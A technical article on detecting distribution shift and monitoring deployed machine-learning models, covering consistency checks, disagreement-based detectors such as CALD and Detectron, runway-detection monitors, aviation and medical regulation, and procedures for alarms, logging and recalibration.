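A model that simulates a physical system can be checked for consistency with itself. In *Round-Trip Consistency*, Scheinker (2026) trained one diffusion model to step a magnetised fluid forward or backward in time. The model runs *i* steps forward from a known state, then *i* steps back. The difference *Cᵢ* between the starting and returned states signals the forward error *Eᵢ*, which nobody can measure when the model is in use. This is a consistency check rather than a distance measure, since it never compares the input with the training data.

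On 50 held-out simulations, the rank correlation between *Cᵢ* and *Eᵢ* was 0.91 to 0.98 at the depths tested, where depth is the number of forward steps. Deferring the 20% of predictions with the highest predicted error cut the mean error, measured in the model's compressed (latent) representation, by 15%. Because errors also grow with depth, Scheinker tried deferring the deepest predictions instead, which cut it by only 5%.

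Scheinker then tested a vortex unlike anything in the training data. After five steps, its round-trip error was higher than that of all 50 familiar simulations. The spread among five repeated forward runs was lower for the vortex than for any familiar simulation, so by that measure it looked like the safest case. However, the test included only one unfamiliar simulation, and the round-trip signal weakened at intermediate depths. On familiar simulations, the spread predicted the size of the error slightly better than the round-trip error did.

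A small round-trip error doesn't prove that the forecast is right. A model that predicts no change in either direction always returns exactly to its starting point, however wrong it is. Scheinker's bound shows what else has to hold:

√*Eᵢ* ≤ √2 *μ*⁻ⁱ (√*Cᵢ* + *δᵢ*)

Here *δᵢ* is the backward model's error when it starts from the true final state. This error is large for the no-change model. *μ* is a lower limit on the fraction of the difference between two states that remains after one backward step. If *μ* is 0.9, the factor *μ*⁻ⁱ is 8.2 after 20 steps, so the guarantee is weak for long forecasts.

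The signal also depends on the system. The rank correlation at a fixed depth was about 0.8 on videos of faces and 0.32 to 0.59 on a standard turbulence benchmark. On a turbulent layer of astrophysical gas, it was only 0.11, and depth alone predicted the error almost as well as possible.

### A procedure for placing the boundary

An engineer can test the link between distance and error before relying on it:

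1. **Hold out whole clusters.** Group the data by chemical family, core structure or operating condition, and retrain the model without each group in turn. Add ordinary cross-validation to cover short distances. Compute each distance from the data used in that particular split.
2. **Bin by distance and plot the error.** Show a high percentile as well as the average, because a few activity cliffs can disappear in an average. With 50 independent points in a bin, the root-mean-square error is uncertain by about 10%, and by more if the points come from only a few clusters.
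3. **Check the shape.** If the curve is flat or falls, distance in these features doesn't track error. Try other features, or train an estimator on measured errors. If different kinds of data have very different curves, give each its own boundary.
4. **Compare with a simple alternative,** as for classifiers. Here it could be the model's own uncertainty or the depth of a forecast.
5. **Place the boundary** where the error first exceeds what the application can tolerate. If the limit is 0.5 and successive bins have errors of 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, the boundary belongs after the third bin.
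6. **Test it on clusters that played no part in steps 1 to 5,** and report the error on both sides along with the share of inputs accepted.

Where a small change in the input is known to change the outcome sharply, the model needs a separate rule for when to trust it. For example, if a particular arrangement of atoms makes a molecule react in a way the model doesn't capture, a chemist can exclude every molecule that contains that arrangement, even those close to the training data.

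## Separate harmful shifts from harmless ones

A shift is harmful if it materially lowers the model's accuracy and benign otherwise. When a detector raises more alarms than usual, the operator knows that the inputs have changed, but not whether the model has become less accurate. To find out, the operator has to examine a batch of recent inputs, usually before the correct answers are available. Treating every change as a fault leads to unnecessary retraining, a problem that *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes for tests that compare inputs one variable at a time.

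### Why a large shift can leave accuracy unchanged

If the right answer for each input stays the same, a shift can change accuracy only by changing how often the model receives inputs it gets wrong. For example, if a bank's model judges salaried and self-employed loan applicants correctly but always misjudges students, its accuracy changes only when the share of students changes.

| Applicants | Before | Large shift | Small shift |
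|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried (model right) | 60% | 10% | 55% |
| Self-employed (model right) | 30% | 80% | 25% |
| Students (model wrong) | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| **Accuracy** | **90%** | **90%** | **80%** |

The large shift replaces half of the inputs with others that the model handles equally well, so accuracy stays at 90%. The small shift replaces a tenth of the inputs and doubles the model's error rate.

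Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, express this as an exact identity:

fall in accuracy = E[ (*r* − 1) *ℓ* ]

The average is over inputs from before the shift. *r* is how many times as common an input is after the shift as before, and *ℓ* is 1 if the model gets the input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. In the small shift, *r* is 2 for students, so accuracy falls by (2 − 1) × 10% = 10 points. Changes among the other applicants don't affect accuracy because *ℓ* is 0 for them, but a distance score can respond to those changes just as strongly.

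Accuracy can't fall by more than the share of inputs that a shift replaces, so a very small shift is safe. A large one may do a lot of harm or none.

### Fourteen shifts, half of them harmful

Nguyen and colleagues compared detectors on both kinds of shift, using two prior-fitted networks (PFNs), TabPFN and TabICL. Developers pretrain PFNs on millions of synthetic tables. Given a table of labelled examples, a PFN predicts the labels of new rows without further training. Seven of the 14 datasets were ordinary tables, and the other seven were images or text that a pretrained encoder had turned into features.

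Each dataset has a natural split. In one, the labelled examples come from forests at 2,000 to 2,500 metres and the new ones from above 3,000 metres, where TabPFN's accuracy falls from 90% to 7%. In another, the model predicts income from 1994 US census records. The labelled examples are men and the new ones are women, and accuracy rises from 82% to 91%.

The benchmark counts a shift as harmful if accuracy falls by more than 4.8 points, which makes seven shifts harmful and seven benign. This limit is based on the sample size, not on what a user could tolerate. With 1,280 examples on each side, a larger fall would occur by chance at most 5% of the time. Two of the "benign" shifts, in bank marketing data and in photographs of celebrities, lower accuracy by 4.4 and 4.5 points. With twice as many examples, the limit would have been 3.4 points and both would have counted as harmful.

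The detectors checked batches of 128 inputs, with thresholds that allowed a 5% false-alarm rate on familiar batches. Nearest-neighbour distance caught at least 95% of the harmful batches on six of the seven harmful datasets, but it also flagged every batch from five of the seven benign datasets. It caught only 10% of batches from CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, even though accuracy fell by 12 points on that set.

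Pretraining TabPFN to cope with gradually changing data did not remove the need for a detector. On the shifted data, this version was on average 1.4 points less accurate than the standard one.

### Test how easily a model can change its answers

Disagreement tests try to measure something closer to harm than distance does. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, reasoned that if the training data settle the answers for a new batch, a classifier can't easily change those answers and still do well on the training data. The members of an ordinary ensemble disagree only by accident, whereas their method, Detectron, trains classifiers to disagree:

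1. Fine-tune a copy of the deployed model to stay accurate on the training data while contradicting the original on the new batch.
2. Set aside the inputs on which the copy succeeds in disagreeing, and train another copy on the rest, up to a total of five.
3. Calculate the share of the batch on which any copy disagreed.
4. Do the same for 100 familiar batches, and raise an alarm if the new share is higher than 95% of theirs.

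In a batch of *m* inputs, each disagreement gets a weight of 1/(*m* + 1). Disagreeing with the model on all 50 inputs of a batch therefore has a total weight of 50/51, slightly less than getting one more training example right, so accuracy on the training data comes first.

Given just ten tissue images from a new hospital, Detectron detected the shift in 97% of trials, compared with 16% for the relative Mahalanobis score. The inputs it disagreed on first also tended to be ones the model had got wrong. But all three shifts tested were harmful, so the experiments don't show whether Detectron avoids flagging harmless ones.

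Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, turn disagreement into an estimate of the error rate. The disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers is how often they disagree on the new data minus how often they disagree on familiar data. If one of the "classifiers" is the truth, disagreement with it is simply error, so

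error on new data = error on familiar data + discrepancy between the model and the truth

Without labels for the new data, nobody knows how much higher a model's error is there than on familiar data. One method estimates an upper limit by training a second model, called a critic, to disagree with the first as often as possible on new inputs while agreeing with it on familiar ones. It then assumes that the true increase in error is no larger than the increase in disagreement. For example, if the model errs on 8% of familiar inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of familiar inputs and 15% of new ones, the error on new data should be at most 8 + (15 − 3) = 20%, plus an allowance for sampling. An operator can compare this upper limit with the error rate they can tolerate, but a high limit doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen.

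Both methods need the training data and extra training whenever they check a batch. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with D3M, which gives the model a last layer that outputs a distribution over class scores. D3M draws many sets of answers for a batch and finds the set that differs most from the model's usual answers. It raises an alarm if that difference is unusually large compared with the differences for familiar batches.

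In tests on hospital records, D3M monitored models that predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. One model, trained on data from before 2018, lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. Another, trained on patients aged 18 to 52, did worse as the share of patients from other age groups grew, and D3M detected this about as well as the best alternatives.

However, D3M's detection rate varied a lot between runs. For batches of 50 heart patients, it averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 33 points. The paper's comparison with Detectron also appears to give D3M an advantage, because D3M ran at a 10% false-alarm rate, while the Detectron figures match those Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%.

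### How CALD works

CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, adapts this idea to PFNs. It fine-tunes only the decoder, the small final part of the network that turns features into class probabilities:

1. Give the model its usual labelled table, another 128 labelled familiar examples (the "anchor" set) and the new batch. Record its answers for the batch.
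2. Fine-tune the decoder for 50 steps to predict the anchor labels correctly while moving probability away from the recorded answers.
3. Measure the final loss on the anchor set, then restore the original decoder.
4. Repeat this for 50 familiar batches, and raise an alarm if the new batch's loss is below the lowest 5% of theirs.

An unusually low loss is the warning sign because it means the model could change its answers on the batch without getting worse on the anchor set. If *g_a* is the gradient of the anchor loss, *g_e* the gradient of the disagreement loss and *η* the learning rate, one training step changes the anchor loss by approximately

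−*η* ( ‖*g_a*‖² + *g_a* · *g_e* )

Suppose the decoder has only two weights and *g_a* is (1, 0). On a familiar batch, the model is confident, so contradicting its predictions produces a large *g_e* that strongly opposes *g_a*. If *g_e* is (−0.8, 0.6), the anchor loss falls by only 0.2*η*. On a foreign batch, the model is less confident, so *g_e* may be smaller and unrelated to *g_a*, for example (0, 0.3). The anchor loss then falls by *η*, five times as much.

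This mechanism has good experimental support. AUROC fell to exactly 0.5 when the researchers removed the disagreement term, and the gradients behaved as predicted on nine of the ten datasets they examined. They also proved that a sufficiently extreme shift lowers the expected anchor loss, but none of the ten datasets met the proof's condition.

CALD is slower than a distance score. Fifty steps on TabPFN take 8.4 seconds per batch on a high-end GPU, while the slowest of the 15 baseline detectors takes 0.67 seconds. Ten steps take 1.7 seconds and reach at least 95% of the final AUROC on nearly every dataset.

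### How well CALD separates the two kinds of shift

The table averages the benchmark's results over the seven harmful and seven benign datasets. The class-probability test compares the model's probabilities on the new batch with those on familiar inputs. Maximum mean discrepancy does the same for features.

| Detector | Harmful batches flagged | Benign batches left alone |
|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 57% |
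| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Softmax baseline | 95% | 45% |
| Class-probability test | 88% | 47% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 65% | 61% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94% | 17% |
| Nearest neighbour | 86% | 14% |
| Mahalanobis | 64% | 13% |

CALD on TabICL has the best combination of the two rates, but it still flags more than 40% of benign batches. On TabPFN, it does no better than the class-probability test, which takes much less compute.

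CALD's worst false alarms were on the Bank and Diabetes data. The Bank data record marketing calls made before and after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and CALD flagged at least 98% of the later batches with either model. The Diabetes data shift from emergency to planned hospital admissions, and CALD flagged at least 92% of the planned-admission batches even though accuracy rose by 2.3 points. With TabPFN, this harmless shift lowered the anchor loss by 0.35. The shift to tissue images from a new hospital lowered the anchor loss by only 0.07, although accuracy fell by 8.9 points.

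Some of the cases where CALD correctly raised no alarm are also less convincing than they look. CALD raises an alarm only when the anchor loss is low. On the census data, the loss separated men from women perfectly but was higher for women, so CALD raised no alarm. This could be a sensible result, since the model was more accurate for women. But the loss was also higher than usual in two cases where accuracy fell slightly (the celebrity photographs with TabICL and a shift between US states with TabPFN), and CALD raised no alarm for at least 97% of those batches.

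### Tuning on known shifts

For each dataset and model, the researchers chose CALD's learning rate from three values, taking the largest for which the losses on familiar and shifted batches stayed in a stable order late in fine-tuning. This choice requires batches already known to have shifted, which an operator waiting for an unknown shift doesn't have. The conformal false-alarm guarantee also doesn't cover the main results, because it requires settings fixed in advance.

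A fixed learning rate of 0.001 restores the guarantee, which limits false alarms to about 7% with 50 calibration batches. The observed average was between 6.4% and 6.8% under several kinds of stress. AUROC fell by only 0.005 on average, but individual results changed a lot. With TabPFN, the detection rate fell from 100% to 37% on drawings and paintings and rose from 19% to 100% on the new hospital's tissue images.

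### Check for a drop in confidence

Nguyen and colleagues tested a second signal, the difference between the average probability the model gives the true label on familiar examples and the average probability it gives its top-ranked label on the new batch. The table gives results for TabPFN with the fixed learning rate. The tissue images count twice, once with features from each of two encoders.

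| Test | Harmful batches flagged | Benign batches left alone |
|---|---|---|
| CALD | 80% | 50% |
| Drop in confidence | 97% | 76% |
| Alarm only if both agree | 77% | 83% |

The researchers recommend using confidence alongside CALD, but in these results confidence alone does better than CALD on both counts, without fine-tuning. This fits the earlier finding that plain confidence is hard to beat at ranking a classifier's errors. Requiring both tests to agree makes sense mainly when false alarms are a serious problem.

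These figures also look much better than the softmax baseline's, although both methods use the highest class probability. The direction of the test probably explains part of the difference. The baseline flagged every batch of women in the census data, where the second signal showed no drop in confidence, so unusually high confidence presumably triggered the flags. An operator looking for harm should ignore such rises.

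The confidence test depends on calibration, so it would miss a model that stays confident while its accuracy collapses. The opposite happened on the Bank data, where confidence fell sharply and the test flagged every batch, although accuracy fell by only 4.4 points.

### The limit on tracking harm without labels

Nguyen and colleagues conclude from their identity that no feature-based monitor can track harm perfectly. The fall in accuracy depends only on the inputs the model gets wrong, while the features change with the whole batch.

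If the bank has labelled examples of every kind of applicant, it can measure the model's error rate for each kind and average these rates, weighted by each kind's share of the new batch, as in the loan table. But if farmers start to apply and the bank has no labelled examples of farmers, it can't estimate the error rate for them this way. The model may be right about all of them or wrong about all of them, and the unlabelled applications are identical in both cases. Any monitor that uses only those applications must give the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one.

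Monitoring without labels also fails if the right answers change while the inputs stay the same, for example when a recession makes previously safe borrowers default. The researchers imitated this on ten datasets by swapping the class labels. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points, but on nine datasets CALD's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. On the tenth, the sampling had also slightly changed the inputs.

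### What a small labelled sample adds

Labeling a random sample of inputs measures any fall in accuracy directly, whatever caused it. Suppose a model is normally 90% accurate, so an operator who labels 100 random inputs from a suspicious batch would expect about ten errors. If the operator treats 16 or more errors as a sign of harm, the chance of a false alarm is about 4%, and the chance of detecting a fall to 80% accuracy is about 87%. Detecting a fall to 85% with similar reliability takes roughly 350 labels.

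The sample that the operator labels has to come from the whole batch. Labeling only the inputs that a distance detector flagged would measure the error rate on unusual inputs, which may be high even when overall accuracy hasn't changed.

The operator can then use a monitor that works without labels to decide when labelling is worthwhile. False alarms matter less because each one leads to 100 labels rather than to retraining, so the monitor's threshold can be sensitive. The operator should still occasionally label a batch that raised no alarm, in case the right answers have changed.

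Nguyen, Shui and colleagues mention existing monitors that use true labels as they arrive, sometimes after a delay, and others that ask experts for labels from time to time. The delay varies between applications. A hospital learns within two weeks whether a 14-day mortality prediction was right, so the monitor that works without labels only has to cover those two weeks. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and until then an expert can only predict the outcome.

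## Run the detector alongside a stated envelope

Batch tests can show that a model has become less accurate, but the crew of a landing aircraft need a decision about each image as it arrives. A stated envelope and a detector can both provide one, and each has advantages.

A stated envelope is easy to check and certify, and people can read it before they use the tool. A pilot who knows that a runway finder needs clear daylight can plan not to rely on it at dusk. A detector gives no result until an input arrives, and even then the operator can't tell from a nearest-neighbour distance of 0.8 whether the lens is dirty, the runway is unusual or the threshold is too strict. But a detector can react to conditions that nobody thought to list in the envelope.

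### Three monitors for one runway finder

Dario and colleagues ran both kinds of check on their runway-detection model. After removing the training images outside the landing cone, they trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 of the rest, which showed 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, and some of these images were outside the cone. Three monitors checked each image:

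1. **Landing cone.** A program compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the six written ranges. It can't check the written conditions on weather, because the dataset has no weather records.
2. **Image check.** A second program measures brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It fits a distribution to each property over the training images and cuts off the extremes, for example the outer 1%. It rejects an image if any of the four properties is out of range.
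3. **Inner-output monitor.** A box test reads the values in the network's last layer before the output, for each runway the model detects. The boxes cover only values from correct detections on training images.

The cone and the image check don't need the model's answer, so they can reject an image before the model runs.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Dario and colleagues evaluated the monitors with three measures from earlier work by Guérin and colleagues. Each is a share of all the test images:

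- **Safety gain:** the model is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- **Residual hazard:** the model is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
- **Availability cost:** the model is right and the monitor rejects the image.

Suppose a model is wrong on 20 of 100 images, and a monitor rejects 8 of those along with 12 that the model got right. The safety gain is 8%, the residual hazard is 12% and the availability cost is also 12%. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate.

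In the runway test, the model was wrong if it missed the runway, marked something else as one, or drew an outline that shared less than 70% of its combined area with the true outline. By this standard, it was wrong on 20.2% of images. The last column of the table follows from the other figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
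| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Landing cone | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image check | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Inner outputs | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Cone and image check | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Cone and inner outputs | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Image check and inner outputs | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

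Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected correct answers on 31% of all images. They rejected 41% of the images, so rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The error rate on accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

Dario and colleagues call the monitors complementary because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, since monitors that rejected images at random and independently of one another would show much the same pattern. The model was wrong on 38% of the images the inner-output monitor rejected, compared with 22% for the cone and 21% for the image check. Adding the image check to the other two caught more errors but did not change the error rate on accepted images.

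In this test, the model was almost as accurate on images outside the cone (78%) as on those inside it (80%). The cone's low score is no reason to drop it, though, because the cone is meant to keep the tool within the conditions that its developers designed it for and a regulator has agreed to.

The image check's false alarms are harder to justify, because it rejected 18% of images even inside the cone. If it cut off 1% at each end of four ranges, it should reject at most 8% of images that resemble the training data. A likely cause is that 22 runways don't represent the variety of the 79 in the test. Setting the ranges on runways held out from training, as with the whole recorded drives described earlier, would give a more realistic false-alarm rate.

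### When the image degrades

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the landing cone couldn't detect any of the changes. The table gives some of the results, with safety gain first and availability cost second in the last two columns.

| Corruption | Model wrong | Image check | Inner outputs |
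|---|---|---|---|
| Mild Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 31.9% / 67.9% | 3.9% / 11.4% |
| Severe Gaussian noise | 81.6% | 81.6% / 18.4% | 4.7% / 8.5% |
| Mild fog | 24.2% | 8.9% / 31.1% | 5.0% / 7.6% |
| Severe fog | 29.3% | 28.1% / 66.6% | 8.0% / 9.0% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 6.0% / 13.4% | 6.2% / 10.8% |

Under mild noise, the image check rejected nearly every image, although the model was right on 68% of them. It also rejected every image under severe noise, which was far more useful because the model was wrong on 82%. The check responds to noise regardless of how much the noise affects the model. Dario and colleagues accept the large loss of availability because they expect such corruption to be rare. That may be reasonable for a passing fault, but an ageing camera with constant mild noise would make the tool permanently unusable.

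The image check can also miss harmful corruption. Under medium frosted-glass blur, the model's error rate nearly doubled, but the check rejected only 19% of images, the same share as before the blur. The blur evidently left all four properties mostly within their ranges. Adding the inner-output monitor raised the safety gain from 6.0% to 11.2%, which is still less than a third of the errors.

With severe noise, the inner-output monitor caught only 6% of the errors. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the same model that the noise disrupts. It also checks only the runways that the model detects, so when the model misses a runway, the monitor may have nothing to check.

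The cone can catch an aircraft that is rolling too steeply even if the camera image looks normal, and the image check can catch a failing camera when the aircraft is in the right place. The inner-output monitor can catch some errors on images that pass both checks. Dario and colleagues conclude that the combined system still rejects too many correct answers for safety-critical use.

### What regulators ask for

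In late 2026, the European aviation regulator EASA was still developing its rules for AI. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, and describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal, which will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation, was still to come. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) had reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

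The AI Act applies only in part so far. It takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds "advanced automation", in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent altogether. An alarm that only signals a nearby person to take over would be useless in such a system.

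In a paper presented in September to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggested questions to put to applicants. They include where the boundaries of the system's operational domain lie, what it should not be used for, and how the applicant will detect and manage data drift, falling performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. Answering the first two requires a stated envelope, and a detector could form part of the answer on drift. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, likewise summarise the certification guidance as requiring operators to supervise environmental conditions during operation and check that they match the training distribution.

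Road regulators rely heavily on the stated envelope. California bars autonomous heavy trucks from local roads with limits of 25 mph or less, except when they need such a road to reach their operational design domain, according to the state DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. A bill in the US Congress, as summarised in congress.wiki's *Stay in Your Lane Act*, would go further by requiring manufacturers to define each system's domain, file the definition with the federal road-safety agency, publish it and keep the system inside it. Technical standards such as *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* cover monitoring after release, with clauses on collecting data in the field and managing changes during operation.

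For medical devices, the written boundary is the intended use, such as finding a specific disease in adults' chest X-rays. The US Food and Drug Administration's December 2024 guidance lets manufacturers submit a plan for later changes to an AI device, including retraining, along with the tests each change must pass. Its January 2025 draft guidance recommends plans for monitoring performance once a device is in use.

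### Alarms as evidence of safety

Developers of safety-critical systems usually have to write a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting measurable requirements for the detector at the start, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. Developers can't test a requirement as vague as "a robust OOD detector".

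Meeting such a requirement doesn't make the system safe. Hodge and colleagues point out that a component that works 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the other 1%. At 30 frames a second, 1% is 18 wrong frames a minute. Isolated errors may do no harm if the system combines each frame with its neighbours, but 18 in a row could shift an aircraft's estimated position for more than half a second. The safety case therefore has to show how errors affect the rest of the system. Hodge and colleagues find that most research on these detectors examines only the effect on the model.

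The earlier tests showed that a model can also be right about foreign inputs. But Hodge and colleagues note that the safety case assumes the system stays in its intended operating domain, so developers can't use it to guarantee safety elsewhere. That is a good reason to reject an input outside the stated envelope, even if the model would probably get it right. Inside the envelope, the developers have said that the tool works, so many alarms there mean that either the detector is too sensitive or the training data don't cover the envelope.

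### What to do when an input arrives

A workable order of checks for the runway finder, which would also suit many other tools, is:

1. **Check the written conditions first.** These checks are cheap and give a reason for each rejection, such as "roll 12°, limit 10°". The crew can check some of them, such as the forecast for fog, before departure. For road vehicles, the standards body ASAM publishes OpenODD, a set of machine-readable formats for writing such conditions.
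2. **Check the image, then run the model and check its inner outputs.** If there is enough computing power, run every check even after one has rejected the image. The combination of alarms helps to find the cause.
3. **Withhold the answer after any alarm, but wait before changing mode.** One rejected frame may need no more than a wait for the next. If rejections persist, start the fallback, with a limit set on complete ordinary approaches.
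4. **Use a fallback that doesn't share the fault.** If fog sets off the alarm, a second camera or the pilot's own view may be no better. A radio landing aid doesn't depend on visibility, and the crew can also abandon the landing.
5. **Require a stable recovery.** Return to normal operation only after the inputs have passed every check for a set time, or the system may switch back and forth.

The fallback also has to start early enough. At 140 knots, an aircraft crosses the whole landing cone in about 75 seconds. An alarm half a mile from the runway leaves 13 seconds for a person to notice it, understand it and act. EASA warns in its September paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough without training, alerts and a way to override the system.

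The consequences of the fallback affect how many monitors are worth running. In the runway test, the three monitors together rejected 40.8% of images to prevent errors on 9.7%. On those figures, using all three is worthwhile only if an undetected error is more than 4.2 times as bad as a fallback (40.8/9.7). For the inner-output monitor alone, the ratio is 2.7. If the fallback is a second look by the pilot, either condition is easily met. Abandoning a landing is more disruptive and carries its own risks.

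The next table suggests how to interpret this system's alarms. The causes it lists are only starting points, since each monitor also raises false alarms.

| Landing cone | Image check | Inner outputs | Likely cause | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Any result | Any result | Use outside the agreed conditions | Don't use the answer, even if it looks right |
| Inside | Alarm | No alarm | Change in camera, light or weather | Inspect the camera and compare with the weather report |
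| Inside | No alarm | Alarm | Ordinary-looking image that the model handles unusually | Save the image for labelling |
| Inside | Alarm | Alarm | Degraded image that may also affect the model | Start the fallback if it persists |

Hodge and colleagues note that different kinds of shift may need different responses. Slowing down to look again can make sense for a blurred road sign, which may become readable as the car gets closer, but it won't help with a sign the model has never learned.

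### Log and review the alarms

For each alarm, the log should record the input, every monitor's score and threshold, the sensor readings, the model's answer and the action taken. It should also record the version numbers of the model and the monitors, because scores from different versions may not be comparable. The log should include a random sample of accepted inputs too, because the residual hazard consists of errors that no monitor flagged, and nobody can estimate it from alarms alone.

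Reviewers can then label the logged inputs and calculate the three measures for real operation. When foreign inputs are rare, most alarms will be false, so a low share of correct alarms doesn't by itself mean the detector is broken. It is better to compare the false-alarm rate in service with the rate set during calibration. If the threshold should reject 5% of ordinary images but rejects 18% in service, the images in service either no longer match the calibration set or never matched it.

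The review should cover several time scales. Hodge and colleagues contrast a lighting failure in a warehouse, which changes a robot's images at once, with growing plants, which change an agricultural robot's images slowly. A count of alarms per minute would reveal the lighting failure, but reviewers have to compare average scores over weeks to detect the effect of plant growth, because the images change so little from one day to the next.

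### Recalibrate after retraining

Hodge and colleagues advise that a shift may require retraining the detector as well as the model, and updating the safety case. How much work this takes depends on the monitor:

- **Landing cone:** the program doesn't change, but engineers must check that the new model still works throughout the cone.
- **Image check:** the ranges need refitting if the training images have changed.
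- **Inner-output monitor:** the boxes need rebuilding after every retraining, even on the same images, because the new network computes different values.

All the thresholds then need a fresh set of held-out inputs, including runways not used in training. Engineers can also run the new system on the logged alarms. If the model still makes a past error and the monitors no longer flag it, that is a reason to delay the release.

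It is risky to add flagged inputs to the detector's reference data merely because they have become common. Suppose a camera often records fog, and engineers refit the detector to accept it without retraining the model. The alarms will stop, but the model will make as many errors in fog as before. The fog images belong in the reference data only when tests against labels show that the model handles them well enough.

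### Turn recurring alarms into written conditions

When reviewers can name what a group of alarms has in common, they can often replace an unexplained score with a rule. Suppose the log contains 300 approaches with low sun glaring off a wet runway. The detector flagged 60 of them, and labelling shows that the model was wrong on 21.

The 35% error rate on flagged approaches would overstate the error rate across all 300, so the reviewers also label 80 of the 240 unflagged approaches and find 4 errors. That suggests about 12 errors among all the unflagged approaches and 33 in total, or 11% of the 300. If the application tolerates an error rate of at most 5%, these conditions shouldn't be in the stated envelope.

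A new condition might exclude landings on a wet runway towards a sun less than 10° above the horizon. A program can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and place, and airports report the state of the runway. The crew would then know before descent that they can't rely on the tool. The detector could warn them only during the approach, and it missed a third of these errors.

The same three measures apply to the rule. If the 300 approaches came from 10,000, the rule would add a safety gain of about 0.3% and an availability cost of about 2.7%, before allowing for overlap with the existing monitors. Engineers should check these figures on later flights, because they chose the 10° limit after seeing the errors. They can also collect labelled images of wet runways in low sun, retrain the model and remove the restriction once tests support it. Whether they add or remove the restriction,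 they have to update the safety case and, where a regulator has approved the limits, go back to the regulator.

If the detector flags a new style of runway marking but the model is right on nearly all of those images, the engineers should recalibrate the detector and leave the written conditions alone. If the flagged images have nothing in common that anyone can describe, the engineers can't write a rule for them, and the detector has to remain the only check on them.
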